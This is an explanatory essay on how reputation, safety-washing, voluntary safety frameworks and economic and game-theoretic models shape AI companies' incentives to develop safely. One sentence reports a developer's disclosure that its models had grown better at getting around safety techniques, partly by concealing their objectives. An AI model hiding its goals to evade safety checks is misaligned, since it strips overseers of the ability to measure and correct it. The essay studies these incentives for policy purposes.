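# Reputation and public image as incentives for AI companies to develop safely, and how they can be manipulated

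## What reputation means for an AI company and how it could reward safety

A company's reputation is what outsiders expect of its future conduct, based on what they know of its past. Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI), such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, depend on outsiders for subscriptions, contracts, skilled recruits, capital and permission to operate. If those outsiders prefer careful companies, a company has a selfish reason to test its models for longer, or to hold back one that could help somebody build a weapon. It also has a selfish reason to look careful, which usually costs less, so concern for its reputation may improve an AI company's image without making it safer.

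*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) calls AI development safe if the resulting systems are unlikely to pose large-scale risks from misuse or accident. This definition is an adequate starting point, although people who work on AI disagree about what "safe" means.

AI companies already describe damage to their reputation as a financial risk. In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, filed to sell shares to the public. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that risk factors fill 93 of the filing's 335 pages. One risk was that models might improve faster than Anthropic could build safeguards, making "safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or reputational harm" more likely. Any company selling shares in the United States has to disclose its risks, and lawyers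 tend to make these lists long. The passage is therefore decent evidence that Anthropic sees the danger, but it does little to show that the company spends money because of it.

### The audiences

Consumers can cancel a subscription quickly, but each one matters little and sees only the surface of the product. Business customers matter more because they sign larger contracts and can ask difficult questions beforehand. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reported Anthropic's warning that its dispute with the Pentagon could do "significant reputational harm" however the courts ruled, and could lead customers to delay or drop purchases or demand extra contractual protections. The dispute began when Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A company can therefore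 damage its reputation with some audiences by doing something that others consider cautious.

Staff and recruits have scarce skills that they can offer a company or withhold from it, and staff also see things that outsiders don't. Delaney and colleagues expected a reputation for safety to help a company attract the best people and the most customers. They cited surveys in which most respondents worried about AI, but those surveys don't show that anyone changed jobs as a result.

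Investors supply capital and set its price. Before SpaceX, the parent company of the AI developer xAI, sold shares to the public, a group of safety nonprofits wrote a letter about xAI's practices. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI policy adviser who co-wrote the letter, told WIRED that those practices were worse than other leading developers' "nearly across the board" and exposed SpaceX to more trouble with regulators. Investors who agree can refuse to buy shares or can sell the ones they own. They may have less influence through voting. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), for example, a company belonging to the co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally.

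Governments are customers too, and they can also fine a company or shut it out. SpaceX warned in its prospectus that it might lose access to some markets because of investigations into sexually abusive images made with xAI's tools, according to Reuters' *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery* (2026). Such sanctions are distinct from the reputational penalty, which is the value a company loses because others change how they deal with it, excluding fines, damages and the cost of repairs. The press does not buy from companies or ban them, but its reporting influences those who do.

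These audiences do not all reward the same thing. Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson*, argued that safety warnings from Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had won over engineers, researchers, business buyers and investors, whereas airlines had learned that it was worse to name a fear about their own product than to stay silent. Some buyers may dislike caution. In a post covered by Constantin (2026) in *I take responsibility*, Amodei said rivals sometimes use the strictness of Anthropic's biological safeguards as a selling point against it.

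### From conduct to consequence

For reputation to make a company safer, four things have to happen:

1. The company's conduct becomes visible to outsiders.
2. Outsiders judge correctly whether it was safe.
3. They act on the judgement, by buying or leaving, investing or regulating.
4. The company expects all this and changes its conduct beforehand.

The incentive fails if any one of these fails. The first is the exposure probability, the chance that unsafe conduct becomes known to those who could punish it. Suppose a shortcut in testing saves a company $15 million, but customers would take away $50 million of business if they found out. If the chance of exposure is one in two, the expected loss is $25 million, which is more than the shortcut saves. If the chance is one in five, the expected loss is only $10 million, so the company gains on average by taking the shortcut, even though customers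 would react just as strongly if they found out.

The last step can fail even when outsiders see, judge and act perfectly well. In an AI race, where the faster developer gains and safety work takes time or money, a company may expect to lose more by being late than by being careless. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Jack Clark, 2019) makes this argument. Every company might prefer that they all compete with safe products and still rush, because each fears that another will get to market first. A company may also respond to pressure by spending on publicity if outsiders cannot tell it from safety work.

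### Why outsiders struggle to judge safety

People wouldn't pay much for a car without working brakes, as Askell, Brundage and Clark point out. Drivers soon find out whether their brakes work, but much of AI safety is what economists call a credence good, whose quality buyers can't assess even after using it. Someone who has used a chatbot every day for a year knows whether it is rude or makes things up, but not whether it would help a determined stranger make a pathogen. The risk of catastrophe is even harder to judge, because reputation rests on a record and an event that has never happened leaves none. A reckless company and a careful one may therefore look identical for years.

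Safety test scores are less useful for judging a company than one would hope, because many of them rise with a model's general ability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) scored the general ability of 26 chat models using twelve standard tests of reasoning, mathematics, medical knowledge and other skills, then checked how closely safety benchmarks tracked that score. MT-Bench, which tests how well a model's answers suit human preferences, had a correlation of 78.7% with general ability, while the ability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. A company could therefore raise its "alignment" score just by training a bigger model. Ren and colleagues found high correlations for many safety benchmarks but not all, and they add that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good.

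Developers also have trouble judging how safe their models are. According to Nolan, Anthropic told investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, partly by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they follow human intentions "may decline as a result". Customers have less access to the models than developers do, so they can't judge a model's safety from a press release.

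One would therefore expect reputation to reward safety work that outsiders can see. Delaney and colleagues sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The largest group, 31 papers, dealt with better use of human feedback in training. Some of these methods already keep chatbots from insulting their users, which spares companies embarrassment. None of the papers dealt with containing a model that works against its developer, or with dangers from interactions between AI systems. These findings fit the expectation but don't prove it, because training on human feedback also makes products more useful, companies leave some research unpublished, and the field has changed since 2024.

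### Harm to people outside the bargain

Even customers who know that an AI company's product has caused harm may have little reason to punish the company. If a criminal uses a chatbot to write malware, the victims are strangers to the chatbot's other users, and the product still works for those users. This is third-party harm, meaning harm to people who don't buy from, work for or invest in the company. Some customers do care about strangers, just as some shoppers pay extra for free-range eggs. But the largest dangers people fear from AI would fall on the public at large, and most of the public are not customers who could cancel a contract.

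Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complained that the prospectus had little about the risks to everyone else, and proposed a second prospectus for the public. As a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, Anthropic has a legal duty to balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects and its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. But directors have a lot of room to decide how to balance these, and most companies lack this duty because it binds only those that take this legal form. The pressure to avoid harming third parties therefore has to come mostly from governments, courts and the press.

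AI companies also share a reputation when outsiders cannot tell one developer from another, so one company's accident harms them all. Ortutay quotes Anthropic warning investors about a serious incident involving any frontier AI, even one its own models did not cause. A shared reputation gives each company a reason to want its rivals to be careful, but it also weakens the reward for being careful alone.

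### Safety-washing

In 1986 the environmentalist Jay Westerveld wrote about hotels that left cards in bedrooms asking guests to reuse their towels and save the environment. The hotels saved on laundry and did little else for the environment, and Westerveld called this greenwashing. The best-known source of the AI version of the word is *Safetywashing*, a 2022 essay on the forum LessWrong, which proposed the term for people who make their projects look more helpful to AI safety than they are. Its example was a company that wanted to train AI to operate every kind of software and advertised this as the "safest path to general intelligence". The word is older than the essay, and one commenter recalled hearing it a lot while working in AI ethics in 2018.

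People have since used the term more widely and more loosely. AlgoSoc's *'Safety Washing' at the AI Safety Summit* (2023) used it to criticize the meeting of governments and technology companies at Bletchley Park. Ren and colleagues use it for gains in ability that pass as gains in safety. *Safety Washing*, a 2026 paper on language models, applies it to testing methods that systematically overestimate how safe a model is, which can happen without anyone meaning to deceive.

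Safety-washing here means making a company, a product or a piece of research look safer, or more devoted to safety, than it is. It doesn't require a lie; the towel card was true. A company can publicise its safety team but give the team no power over releases, or talk about "safety" when it means politeness. This harms more than the people it misleads, because if a company can get credit for safety without doing the work, the work earns nothing extra, which removes the second step in the chain.

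Honest error and honest disagreement can both look much like safety-washing from outside. A company may run its tests in good faith, believe the results, and turn out to be wrong. People also often disagree about what safety requires, and they have no agreed way to measure whether a company's approach to AI is the right one, as they do for a factory's emissions. Fearnley and Habli argue in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* that "safety" has stretched to cover both milder harms and entirely new kinds of harm. A company that works on insults and bias may sincerely call that safety, while a critic worried about pandemics sees it as a diversion. Distinguishing safety-washing from honest error or disagreement requires knowing what the company knew when it spoke, which is rarely public.

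### Safety frameworks and voluntary commitments

Much of the argument is about voluntary commitments, which are public promises about conduct that no law obliges a company to make. In a 2026 White House accord, for example, AI companies pledged to work with independent evaluators, according to Neely's *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)* (2026). A safety framework is a more detailed commitment, in which a company publishes which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024. The AI Downside's *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026) lists the usual thresholds as help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and loss of human control. If a company finds that its model has passed a threshold, it says it will restrict the model or not release it.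 But the company also chooses the threshold, runs the test, grades its own compliance, and can rewrite the policy.

### A race to be safest, or to seem so

Amodei holds the hopeful view, which he calls the "race to the top". In this view, a frontier company shows that careful development can also sell, companies begin to compete on safety, and rivals have to match it. Anthropic has argued this for years, and TIME's *Inside Anthropic* described the company as betting that safety could be a winning strategy. In October 2026, Amodei answered a critic by listing nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic commercially and made AI safer. He was appealing to what economists call costly signals, which here are actions that only a careful company can afford.

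Another LessWrong essay, *Don't rely on a race to the top*, makes a milder version of this argument. It accepts that competition improves some things, such as reliability, because customers notice when a model is unreliable and complain, and the developer hurries to fix it. But pressure to be safer does not ensure that every company acts safely, and the essay notes that Meta published its safety framework 17 months after Anthropic. On this view, companies do compete to be safer, but too slowly, and someone also has to set a minimum standard.

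Sceptics think the companies compete to seem safe, but their complaints differ so much that no single change of conduct would satisfy all four below. In Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026), Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, says that all the companies "succumb to the incentives" and could have cooled the race by pushing to turn their voluntary commitments into law. *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), from the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, objects that Anthropic brands itself as safe while racing to build AI that improves itself. In *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute also speaks of a "veneer of safety", but for nearly the opposite reason. Khlaaf thinks Anthropic has worried too much about future catastrophes and too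 little about the harm chatbots do now. The campaigner Elmore argues in *Anthropic delenda est* that it is safety-washing even to claim that anyone can safely build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), because nobody knows that to be true.

Underneath, both camps assume that companies respond to what outsiders reward. They differ over whether outsiders can tell the real thing from the imitation, and whether they would act on it if they could. The evidence on this comes in several kinds:

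- Formal models, of markets and of AI races, show under which assumptions a good name pays for safety. They can't show that the assumptions hold.
- Controlled experiments with people, auditors or AI models can isolate a cause. How far a laboratory resembles a boardroom is a matter of judgement.
- Share-price studies estimate what investors expect a scandal to cost a company beyond fines and damages. A falling price does not show that the company then became safer.
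- Ratings and disclosure rules in older industries have run long enough for researchers to see whether conduct improved or only the score did. AI may differ from restaurants or chemical plants.
- Scorecards of AI companies compare what the companies publish, and reach what they actually do only in part.
- Data on users, staff and investors show whether people act on what they learn about a company, which is the third step in the chain.
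- Case reports set a company's promises beside its later conduct. They seldom settle why it acted as it did.
- Courts and evaluators who work inside a company come closest to what it knew at the time, and so to telling safety-washing from an honest mistake. They have examined few cases so far, and not a random few.

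## Economic models: when a good name pays for safety and when it can be faked

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, examined why a company would keep up the quality of its goods if buyers could neither check them beforehand nor go to court afterwards. In their model, buyers tell each other everything, so a company that passes off shoddy goods loses every customer who wanted better ones. A company whose price only just covers its costs will still always cheat, because it makes no profit on those customers and loses nothing when they leave. A company stays honest only if its price is far enough above cost that the future profits it would forfeit are worth more than the one-time gain from cheating.

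In *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980), the working paper behind a 1983 article, Shapiro calculated how large that margin has to be. Suppose a careful product costs $100 to make, the worst product the law allows costs $60, and the interest rate is 10% per production period. The company then has to charge at least $104, because at any lower price it would make more by passing off the worst product as the careful one. At $104, an honest company earns $4 now and $4 in every later period, which is worth $44 today. A company that sells the worst product for $104 once and then leaves the market also makes $44.

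Buyers may not notice some qualities, such as safety features in Shapiro's example, even after buying a product. If they learn the product's true quality in only one period out of twenty, the margin in this example has to rise from $4 to $80. Customers would then have to pay $180 for something that costs $100 to make, and if they refuse, no company has a selfish reason to make it well.

Reputation therefore encourages safety only if companies earn healthy profits and buyers are watchful. A price war between AI companies lowers their profits, so each has less to lose if customers catch it cutting corners. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reviewed the theory and found that reputation does less for product safety when there are more competitors or their products are more alike.

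A legal minimum standard helps reputation keep companies honest. If the law raised the cost of the worst permitted product from $60 to $80, a company that cheated would save $20 instead of $40, and the margin needed to keep it honest would halve. But a good name would then be worth half as much. Shapiro found that better information for buyers also reduces the value of a good name. A company that customers already trust therefore has a selfish reason to resist both reforms, although in an AI race it might still welcome a standard that slows its rivals.

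### How much safety a good name can pay for

In a simple version of this argument, much depends on the probability of exposure. Suppose a good name earns a company R in each period, and the safety work it is supposed to reflect costs k. Let d be the discount factor, the value today of a dollar due next period. If the company skips the work, outsiders find out with probability q in each period, and the company then loses R for good.

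A company that stays safe earns R − k every period, which is worth (R − k)/(1 − d) today. If it skips the work once, it saves k, but with probability q it loses all of those earnings from the next period on. The expected loss is dq(R − k)/(1 − d). Safety pays if k is no greater than that loss, which rearranges to:

k/R ≤ dq/(1 − d + dq)

The right-hand side is the largest share of its reputational earnings that a purely selfish company would spend on safety. It takes these values:

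| | Exposure probability q = 0.5 | Exposure probability q = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor d = 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.31 |
| Discount factor d = 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.05 |

A patient company whose good name brings in $100 million a year will spend up to $82 million of that on safety if outsiders watch it closely, but only up to $31 million if they rarely see into it. An impatient company that earns as much from its name and is just as hard to see into will spend only up to about $5 million.

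Low visibility and a short horizon are especially harmful together because low visibility delays the punishment, and a short horizon makes delayed punishment count for little. With q at 0.05, a company that always cuts corners goes 20 periods on average before anyone finds out. A dollar due in 20 periods is worth 12 cents today if d is 0.9, but only about a ten-thousandth of a cent if d is 0.5.

A company can have a low discount factor even if its managers are patient. A start-up with an even chance of running out of money within a year should value next year's earnings at less than half of this year's. The same applies to a developer that expects a rival to make its product obsolete. The game models in the next section focus on this competitive pressure.

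Delay weakens the incentive even when exposure is certain. Shapiro (1982), in *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation*, showed that reputation works imperfectly because it rewards quality only after a lag. In the simple model, if the truth is certain to come out but only after ten periods, the limit on k/R is d to the tenth power, or 0.35 for a patient company. That is only slightly higher than the limit when exposure has a one-in-twenty chance each period.

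These figures are illustrations, and most of the simplifications behind them make reputation look like a stronger incentive than it is. Real customers forgive, and they may also punish the wrong company. If a careful developer loses its good name through a false alarm in one period out of five, the 0.82 in the table falls to 0.49, because being careful no longer protects its reputation as well. R should also include only the money that people would take away. If harm to strangers would lead them to take away only a tenth as much, the 0.82 falls to 0.08, so a company might spend generously to protect its customers and almost nothing to protect everyone else.

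### What makes a pledge believable

A careful company may try to prove its intentions early rather than wait years to build a track record. In the 1970s, the economist Michael Spence worked out when this can succeed, using education as his example. Employers can use a degree to identify able people, even if it teaches nothing useful, as long as able people find it easier to get than others do.

By Spence's reasoning, customers can use a pledge to tell careful AI companies from careless ones only if the reputational reward covers the pledge's cost to a careful company but not its cost to a careless one. For example, a pledge to let outsiders test every model and to hold back any that fail might cost a careful company $10 million in delays, and a careless company $60 million because more of its models would fail. If customers reward the pledge with $30 million of extra business, only the careful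 company signs. At $80 million both sign, and customers can't tell from the pledge which company is careful. As people come to care more about safety, a pledge can therefore stop being informative unless its terms get stricter.

A statement such as "we take safety seriously" is cheap talk because it has the same negligible cost for both companies. Both would say it for any reward at all, so a sensible audience ignores it. Cheap talk can still be informative between parties who want the same thing, as when one developer warns another about a security flaw in software they both use. A company selling a product does not usually share its customers' interests in this way.

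*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI has become what the economist George Akerlof called a "market for lemons". Buyers can't tell a careful developer from an imitator with the same marketing, so they discount everyone's claims, and the careful developer can't charge more for its extra care. The paper cites a 2026 survey of 56 people who work in venture capital, 73% of whom agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially. Only 27% thought they had expertise on the subject in-house, and 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. The diagnosis supports the paper's case for independent certification, and the survey is small, but the investors had little reason to exaggerate their own ignorance.

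Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out that a company that publishes its model's weaknesses gives regulators, competitors and people with lawsuits a list of things to attack, while a company that says little avoids this. Disclosure would still be a good signal of safety if every company had to disclose everything, because careless companies would have more weaknesses to report. But disclosure is currently voluntary and nobody verifies it, so a careless company can leave out its worst weaknesses.

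In CSET's *Decoding Intentions* (2023), Imbrie, Daniels and Toner sorted costly signals about AI into four kinds. CSET is the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy institute at Georgetown University, and Toner was then on the board of OpenAI, where the report later became a matter of dispute. The categories come from research on how states convince each other of their intentions, but companies can use them too:

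- Tying hands means making a public commitment that it would be costly to break, such as a promise to test and evaluate AI models.
- Sunk costs fall due at the start, as with a large investment in testing facilities.
- Installment costs fall due in the future, as when a developer accepts continuing verification of its AI systems, or tools that account for how its data centres use AI chips.
- Reducible costs also fall due at the start, but the sender can recover them over time depending on what it does. An example is investment in models whose inner workings people can interpret.

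CSET calls a signal costly if the sender would suffer politically, reputationally or financially for going back on it. This is looser than Spence's condition, and the difference matters most for tying hands. A company spends nothing when it promises to test its models. The promise binds it only if somebody notices that the testing has stopped and holds this against the company, so the promise's force depends on the same exposure probability as before. If a careless company would lose $100 million if caught, but has only a one in twenty chance of being caught, it can make the promise and break it at an expected cost of $5 million.

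Sunk costs have a different weakness, since a careless company with plenty of money can build a testing laboratory as easily as a careful one and then ignore the results. Klein and Leffler still saw a use for conspicuous spending, including advertising, because it shows buyers that a company has something to lose if it can recover the money only by staying in business for years. A well-known brand is a good example because it has little use outside the company. A data centre is a poor one, since the owner could rent the computers to someone else. But a company that cheats loses this investment only if someone discovers the cheating.

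Continuing verification looks the hardest of the four to fake, as long as outsiders do it, because a careless company would have to keep passing the checks or visibly withdraw from them.

### Telling the truth selectively

A company can also mislead people without lying or breaking a promise. *Greenwash* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2011) defines greenwashing as publishing the good news about a company's environmental or social record while withholding the bad. In one of its examples, the cruise line Royal Caribbean publicised its advanced wastewater treatment systems but had installed them on only 3 of its 26 ships, the ones that sailed to Alaska, where the law was strictest. In another, a US government programme let electricity companies report cuts in greenhouse gases project by project. Between 1995 and 2003, participating companies reported reductions while their total emissions rose, and the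 emissions of companies that stayed out fell.

Lyon and Maxwell modelled this behaviour and wrote that their model applies equally well outside environmental matters. In it, a company has two activities, each of which turns out well or badly. The company may not know the results when it reports. It can withhold a result but can't lie about one. If it reports a success and says nothing about the other activity, an activist investigates and has some chance of finding and punishing a hidden failure. The activist leaves alone a company that admits its failure or reports nothing.

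Suppose an AI company tests its model for two dangerous capabilities. Each test that it passes adds $100 million to its market value, and a failed test adds nothing. The company has a good name, so investors think it has a 90% chance of passing any test, but it is slow at testing and has only a 30% chance of knowing each result by the time it reports. This time it knows both results, a pass and a failure. It can do one of three things:

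- If it publishes both results, investors value them at $100 million.
- If it publishes only the pass, they value it at $190 million, because they assume that the other test probably went well or will do.
- If it publishes nothing, they still value it at about $170 million, because they assume that it has no results yet.

Without an activist, the company publishes only the pass. Once the expected penalty for doing so (its size multiplied by the chance of getting caught) exceeds about $20 million, the company does better to say nothing, or "clam up", as Lyon and Maxwell put it. However large the penalty, the company won't publish the failure, because the penalty applies only to half-truths and silence is worth $70 million more than candour.

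The same penalty has a better effect on a company with a bad name and good information. Suppose investors give the company a 20% chance of passing each test, and it has an 80% chance of knowing each result. If it knows of one pass and one failure, it gets $120 million for publishing the pass alone, $100 million for publishing both and about $10 million for publishing neither. An expected penalty of more than $20 million therefore leads it to publish both. In the model, harsher scrutiny always reduces greenwashing, but it can leave the public with more or less information, depending on the company.

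This is a worry for AI because critics are often hardest on the companies that talk most about safety. Lyon and Maxwell saw this with oil companies. Activists denounced BP, which advertised its efforts on climate change, and paid less attention to Exxon, which had spent years casting doubt on the problem. The Center for AI Safety's complaint that Anthropic brands itself as safe while racing is partly of this kind. The complaint may be right, but other developers could conclude that they are better off not making claims that someone can check.

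The company in the example can keep quiet because investors think it may not have run the tests. If they knew it had the results, they would take its silence as a sign of failure. This is why, in Lyon and Maxwell's model, good internal monitoring discourages companies with poor prospects from greenwashing. They suggested that governments encourage companies to adopt such monitoring. A public rule about which tests an AI developer must run, and by when, should help in the same way. Without such a rule, a company could keep its excuse for silence by never running a test that might embarrass it. The model leaves out this possibility. It also treats the company's record as fixed, so it can show what a company would publish but not whether scrutiny makes its products safer.

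What a company publishes also depends on its audience. The University of Michigan's *Brownwashing* describes later research on American companies' environmental claims. Growing companies and those that needed regulators to approve new projects were more likely to exaggerate, while some others understated their achievements. Lyon said this was because companies "communicate based on who's watching them most closely".

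### Sharing a name with careless rivals

The models so far assume that each company has its own reputation. Jean Tirole's *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1996) gives the standard model of a reputation shared by a group. In this model, outsiders see only part of each member's record, so they judge members partly by how the group has behaved. A member with a clean record in a distrusted group gets little credit for it and has less reason to keep it clean. Distrust can outlast the members who caused it, because newcomers inherit the group's bad reputation and gain too little from honesty to make it worthwhile.

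The inequality from earlier shows how careless rivals can weaken a careful company's incentive. A patient company with its own name and an exposure probability of 0.05 would spend up to 31% of its reputational earnings on safety. Suppose instead that it shares a name with four careless rivals, each with the same exposure probability, and that a scandal at any of them destroys the name for all. The name then has only an 81% chance of surviving the rivals' conduct for one period. This makes the company's future earnings less certain, so the limit falls from 31% to 12%. If each company loses only a fraction of its business in a scandal, companies can also free-ride, because a careless company saves the whole cost of safety while its rivals bear most of the loss.

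Trout, who works for the AI insurer Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, applied this theory to the developers of the most advanced AI. Trout thinks a shared reputation matters less for the everyday reliability of consumer chatbots, which customers can judge fairly well, than for rare catastrophes. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the public and regulators turned against the whole American nuclear industry, and its companies came to see themselves as "hostages of each other". Trout expects a comparable AI accident to hurt careful developers along with the careless one, and therefore expects all of them to spend too little on prevention.

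Companies that share a reputation have a reason to police each other, but also a reason to hide each other's failures. Trout reports that nuclear companies eventually policed each other unusually well, with regulators in the background. But when the owner of Three Mile Island sued the plant's manufacturer and damaging evidence about both companies began to come out, other nuclear companies pressed them to settle, and they did. AI developers who fear for their industry's reputation might push a reckless rival to improve, or they might prefer to keep its behavior quiet.

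Good intentions would not solve the whole problem either. Trout also describes what philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. If several well-meaning developers each decide alone whether a model is safe to release, the most optimistic one decides for everybody. Suppose a model is dangerous and each developer has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one releases it is 23% with five developers and 40% with ten. Concern for reputation doesn't help, because a developer that sincerely believes its model is safe doesn't expect a scandal.

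Trout proposes compulsory insurance as a remedy, which would suit Trout's employer, although the company did not fund the research. The argument that companies free-ride doesn't depend on that remedy. How well the argument fits AI depends on whether the public would blame the whole industry for one company's accident. There has not yet been an AI accident on the scale of Three Mile Island to test this.

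### Who bears the loss in an AI supply chain

Many people use AI models through another company's product. If a travel agency's chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the customer may blame the agency without knowing who built the model. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models this situation, with one model provider selling access to several competing businesses. The paper assumes that only the businesses lose reputation or pay penalties when something goes wrong. The provider gains from safety only because a safer model is worth more to the businesses, which lets it charge them higher fees.

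In Tsoy's model, the provider decides how much to spend on safety, then bargains over fees with each business separately. Suppose an extra $1 million of safety training would save five businesses $400,000 each. The training is worth $2 million to them, but if the provider can bargain for only 40% of that, it gets back $800,000 and doesn't do the training. Each business would be willing to pay a fifth of the cost, but they negotiate separately and have no arrangement for sharing it. The provider may therefore spend less on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit.

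The businesses, by contrast, tend to spend too much on safety. A travel agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals, so it spends more on safety than would maximise the profits of the industry as a whole. When competition is intense enough, it also spends more than would be best for the industry and its customers together, although neither measure directly includes the harm that accidents do to people. More competition doesn't always make AI safer, because it also lowers profits, and in some cases the businesses and the provider together end up spending less on safety.

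Tsoy finds that if the law moves part of the existing liability for accidents from the businesses to the provider, the provider raises its fees to match and spends the same on safety as before. Additional liability can increase safety spending, provided that safety work can prevent most of the accidents in question. A required minimum level of safety also increases spending, but the provider may leave the market if the minimum is too strict.

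The assumption that providers have no reputation at stake is too strong for companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell chatbots under their own names. Anthropic also warns investors about reputational harm. The assumption fits better when a model runs inside another company's product and users don't know who made it. Tsoy's economic model also excludes catastrophic risks. It covers lower-impact failures, such as toxic language and bad advice, which become steadily rarer as a developer collects more safety data. Businesses will pay for a safer AI model because they see these failures often enough to know what avoiding them is worth, but they have no such experience with catastrophes.

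## Game models of AI races with exposure and media coverage

The models so far mostly describe companies that calculate what a good reputation is worth and then decide how to behave. Evolutionary game theory doesn't assume this foresight. Each member of a population follows a simple strategy, such as always skipping safety work, and earns a payoff that depends on the strategies of the members it interacts with. Members that earn less tend to copy those that earn more, and occasionally one tries a strategy at random. Researchers then calculate or simulate which strategies spread. This approach suits an industry whose companies watch each other closely, but the simulated populations often contain 50 or 100 developers, while only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI.

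The Anh Han of Teesside University is an author of every model in this section. The models share many assumptions, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

### One round of the race

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, modelled two developers competing over many rounds. In each round, customers spend an amount b on AI products, and the developers divide it in proportion to their speed. A safe developer pays c for safety work and moves at speed 1. An unsafe developer pays nothing and moves at a higher speed, s. With probability q, outsiders find out that a developer was unsafe, and nobody uses its products in that round. The payoffs for one round are:

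| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is safe | b/2 − c | (1 − q)b/(s + 1) + qb − c |
| Developer is unsafe | (1 − q)sb/(s + 1) | (1 − q²)b/2 |

Han and colleagues usually set b at 4, c at 1 and s at 1.5. If there is no chance of exposure, a safe developer facing a safe rival gets half the market and pays for its safety work, which leaves 1. An unsafe developer facing the same rival gets 60% of the market because it is faster, and it has no safety costs, so it earns 2.4. Against an unsafe rival, a safe developer earns 0.6 and an unsafe one earns 2. Skipping safety work is therefore more profitable whatever the rival does.

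Exposure reduces an unsafe developer's payoff against a safe rival from 2.4 to 2.4(1 − q). Being safe against that rival earns 1, so it is the better choice if q is above about 0.58. Against an unsafe rival, q only has to exceed about 0.43, because the safe developer gets the whole market whenever outsiders catch the other one. Between these two values, a developer earns more by doing the opposite of its rival. If q is 0.5, for example, a developer facing an unsafe rival earns 1.8 by being safe and 1.5 by being unsafe, while one facing a safe rival earns 1 and 1.2 respectively.

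This depends on customers moving to the careful rival after a scandal. If they left the whole industry, as in the models of shared reputation, the safe developer would gain much less. An exposure probability of 0.58 per round is also a lot to expect when most outsiders can't judge an AI model's safety even after using it.

### A final prize can outweigh exposure

The race ends when a developer completes a set number of steps, W. The winner takes a prize, B, which represents dominating a market, and developers that finish together share it. An unsafe developer always finishes before a safe one. If it is exposed, it loses customers but no progress, so it can still win even when everyone knows it is reckless.

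Even a small prize raises the exposure probability needed to make safe development the more profitable choice. Let x be the prize divided by the number of steps, and q the exposure probability. Two safe developers share the prize, which adds x/2 to each one's payoff per round. An unsafe developer facing a safe rival takes the whole prize in two-thirds of the time, which adds 1.5x. Leaving aside the risk of a disaster, safe development is more profitable only if 1 + x/2 is greater than 2.4(1 − q) + 1.5x. If x is 0.5, q has to exceed 0.79, compared with 0.58 when there is no prize. If x is 1 or more, even certain exposure is not enough. In the short races that Han and colleagues studied, the prize was 10,000 and there were 100 steps, so x was 100.

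The other thing that can deter an unsafe developer is a disaster, which would cost it everything it had earned. In a short race, where the prize dwarfs ordinary sales, Han and colleagues found two thresholds for the probability of disaster:

- Developers as a group earn more if they are all safe once the probability exceeds 1 − 1/s, or 0.33 when s is 1.5.
- Copying leads them to safety only once it exceeds 1 − 1/(3s), or 0.78.

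The 3 in the second threshold comes from how developers win the prize. An unsafe developer wins all of it against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one. A safe developer wins half against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one, so on average it wins a third as much as an unsafe developer, before any adjustment for speed. Between the two thresholds, developers skip safety work even though all of them would earn more if they all did it. With five developers instead of two, the upper threshold rises from 0.78 to 0.94, because one unsafe developer can take the prize from all the others.

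Neither threshold depends on the exposure probability. It does matter in a long race, where the prize is so distant that developers care mainly about sales. Han and colleagues tried a version in which an exposed developer also loses its customers for many later rounds, which is closer to what reputation means here. This made no difference in short races. In very long ones, it deterred developers as effectively as guaranteed exposure would, even when the chance of exposure in any one round was small, because outsiders find out eventually and these developers value distant sales as much as present ones. The formula in the previous section gives the same result. As the discount factor d approaches 1, a company will spend almost all its reputational earnings on safety for any q above zero.

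Reputation could therefore restrain AI companies that expect to compete for customers for decades, but it might do little to restrain those that expect to gain a decisive lead within a few years. Companies that expect such a lead would presumably race the same way even if they were mistaken.

Han and colleagues also concluded that when the risk of disaster is low, unsafe development is better for "social welfare" and rules against it would do harm. This conclusion needs more caution because they measured welfare by the developers' average earnings. In one version of the model, a disaster also hurts the rival developer, but nobody outside the race loses anything in any version. If careless AI development harms the public, society should tolerate it in a narrower range of conditions than these models imply, and perhaps in none.

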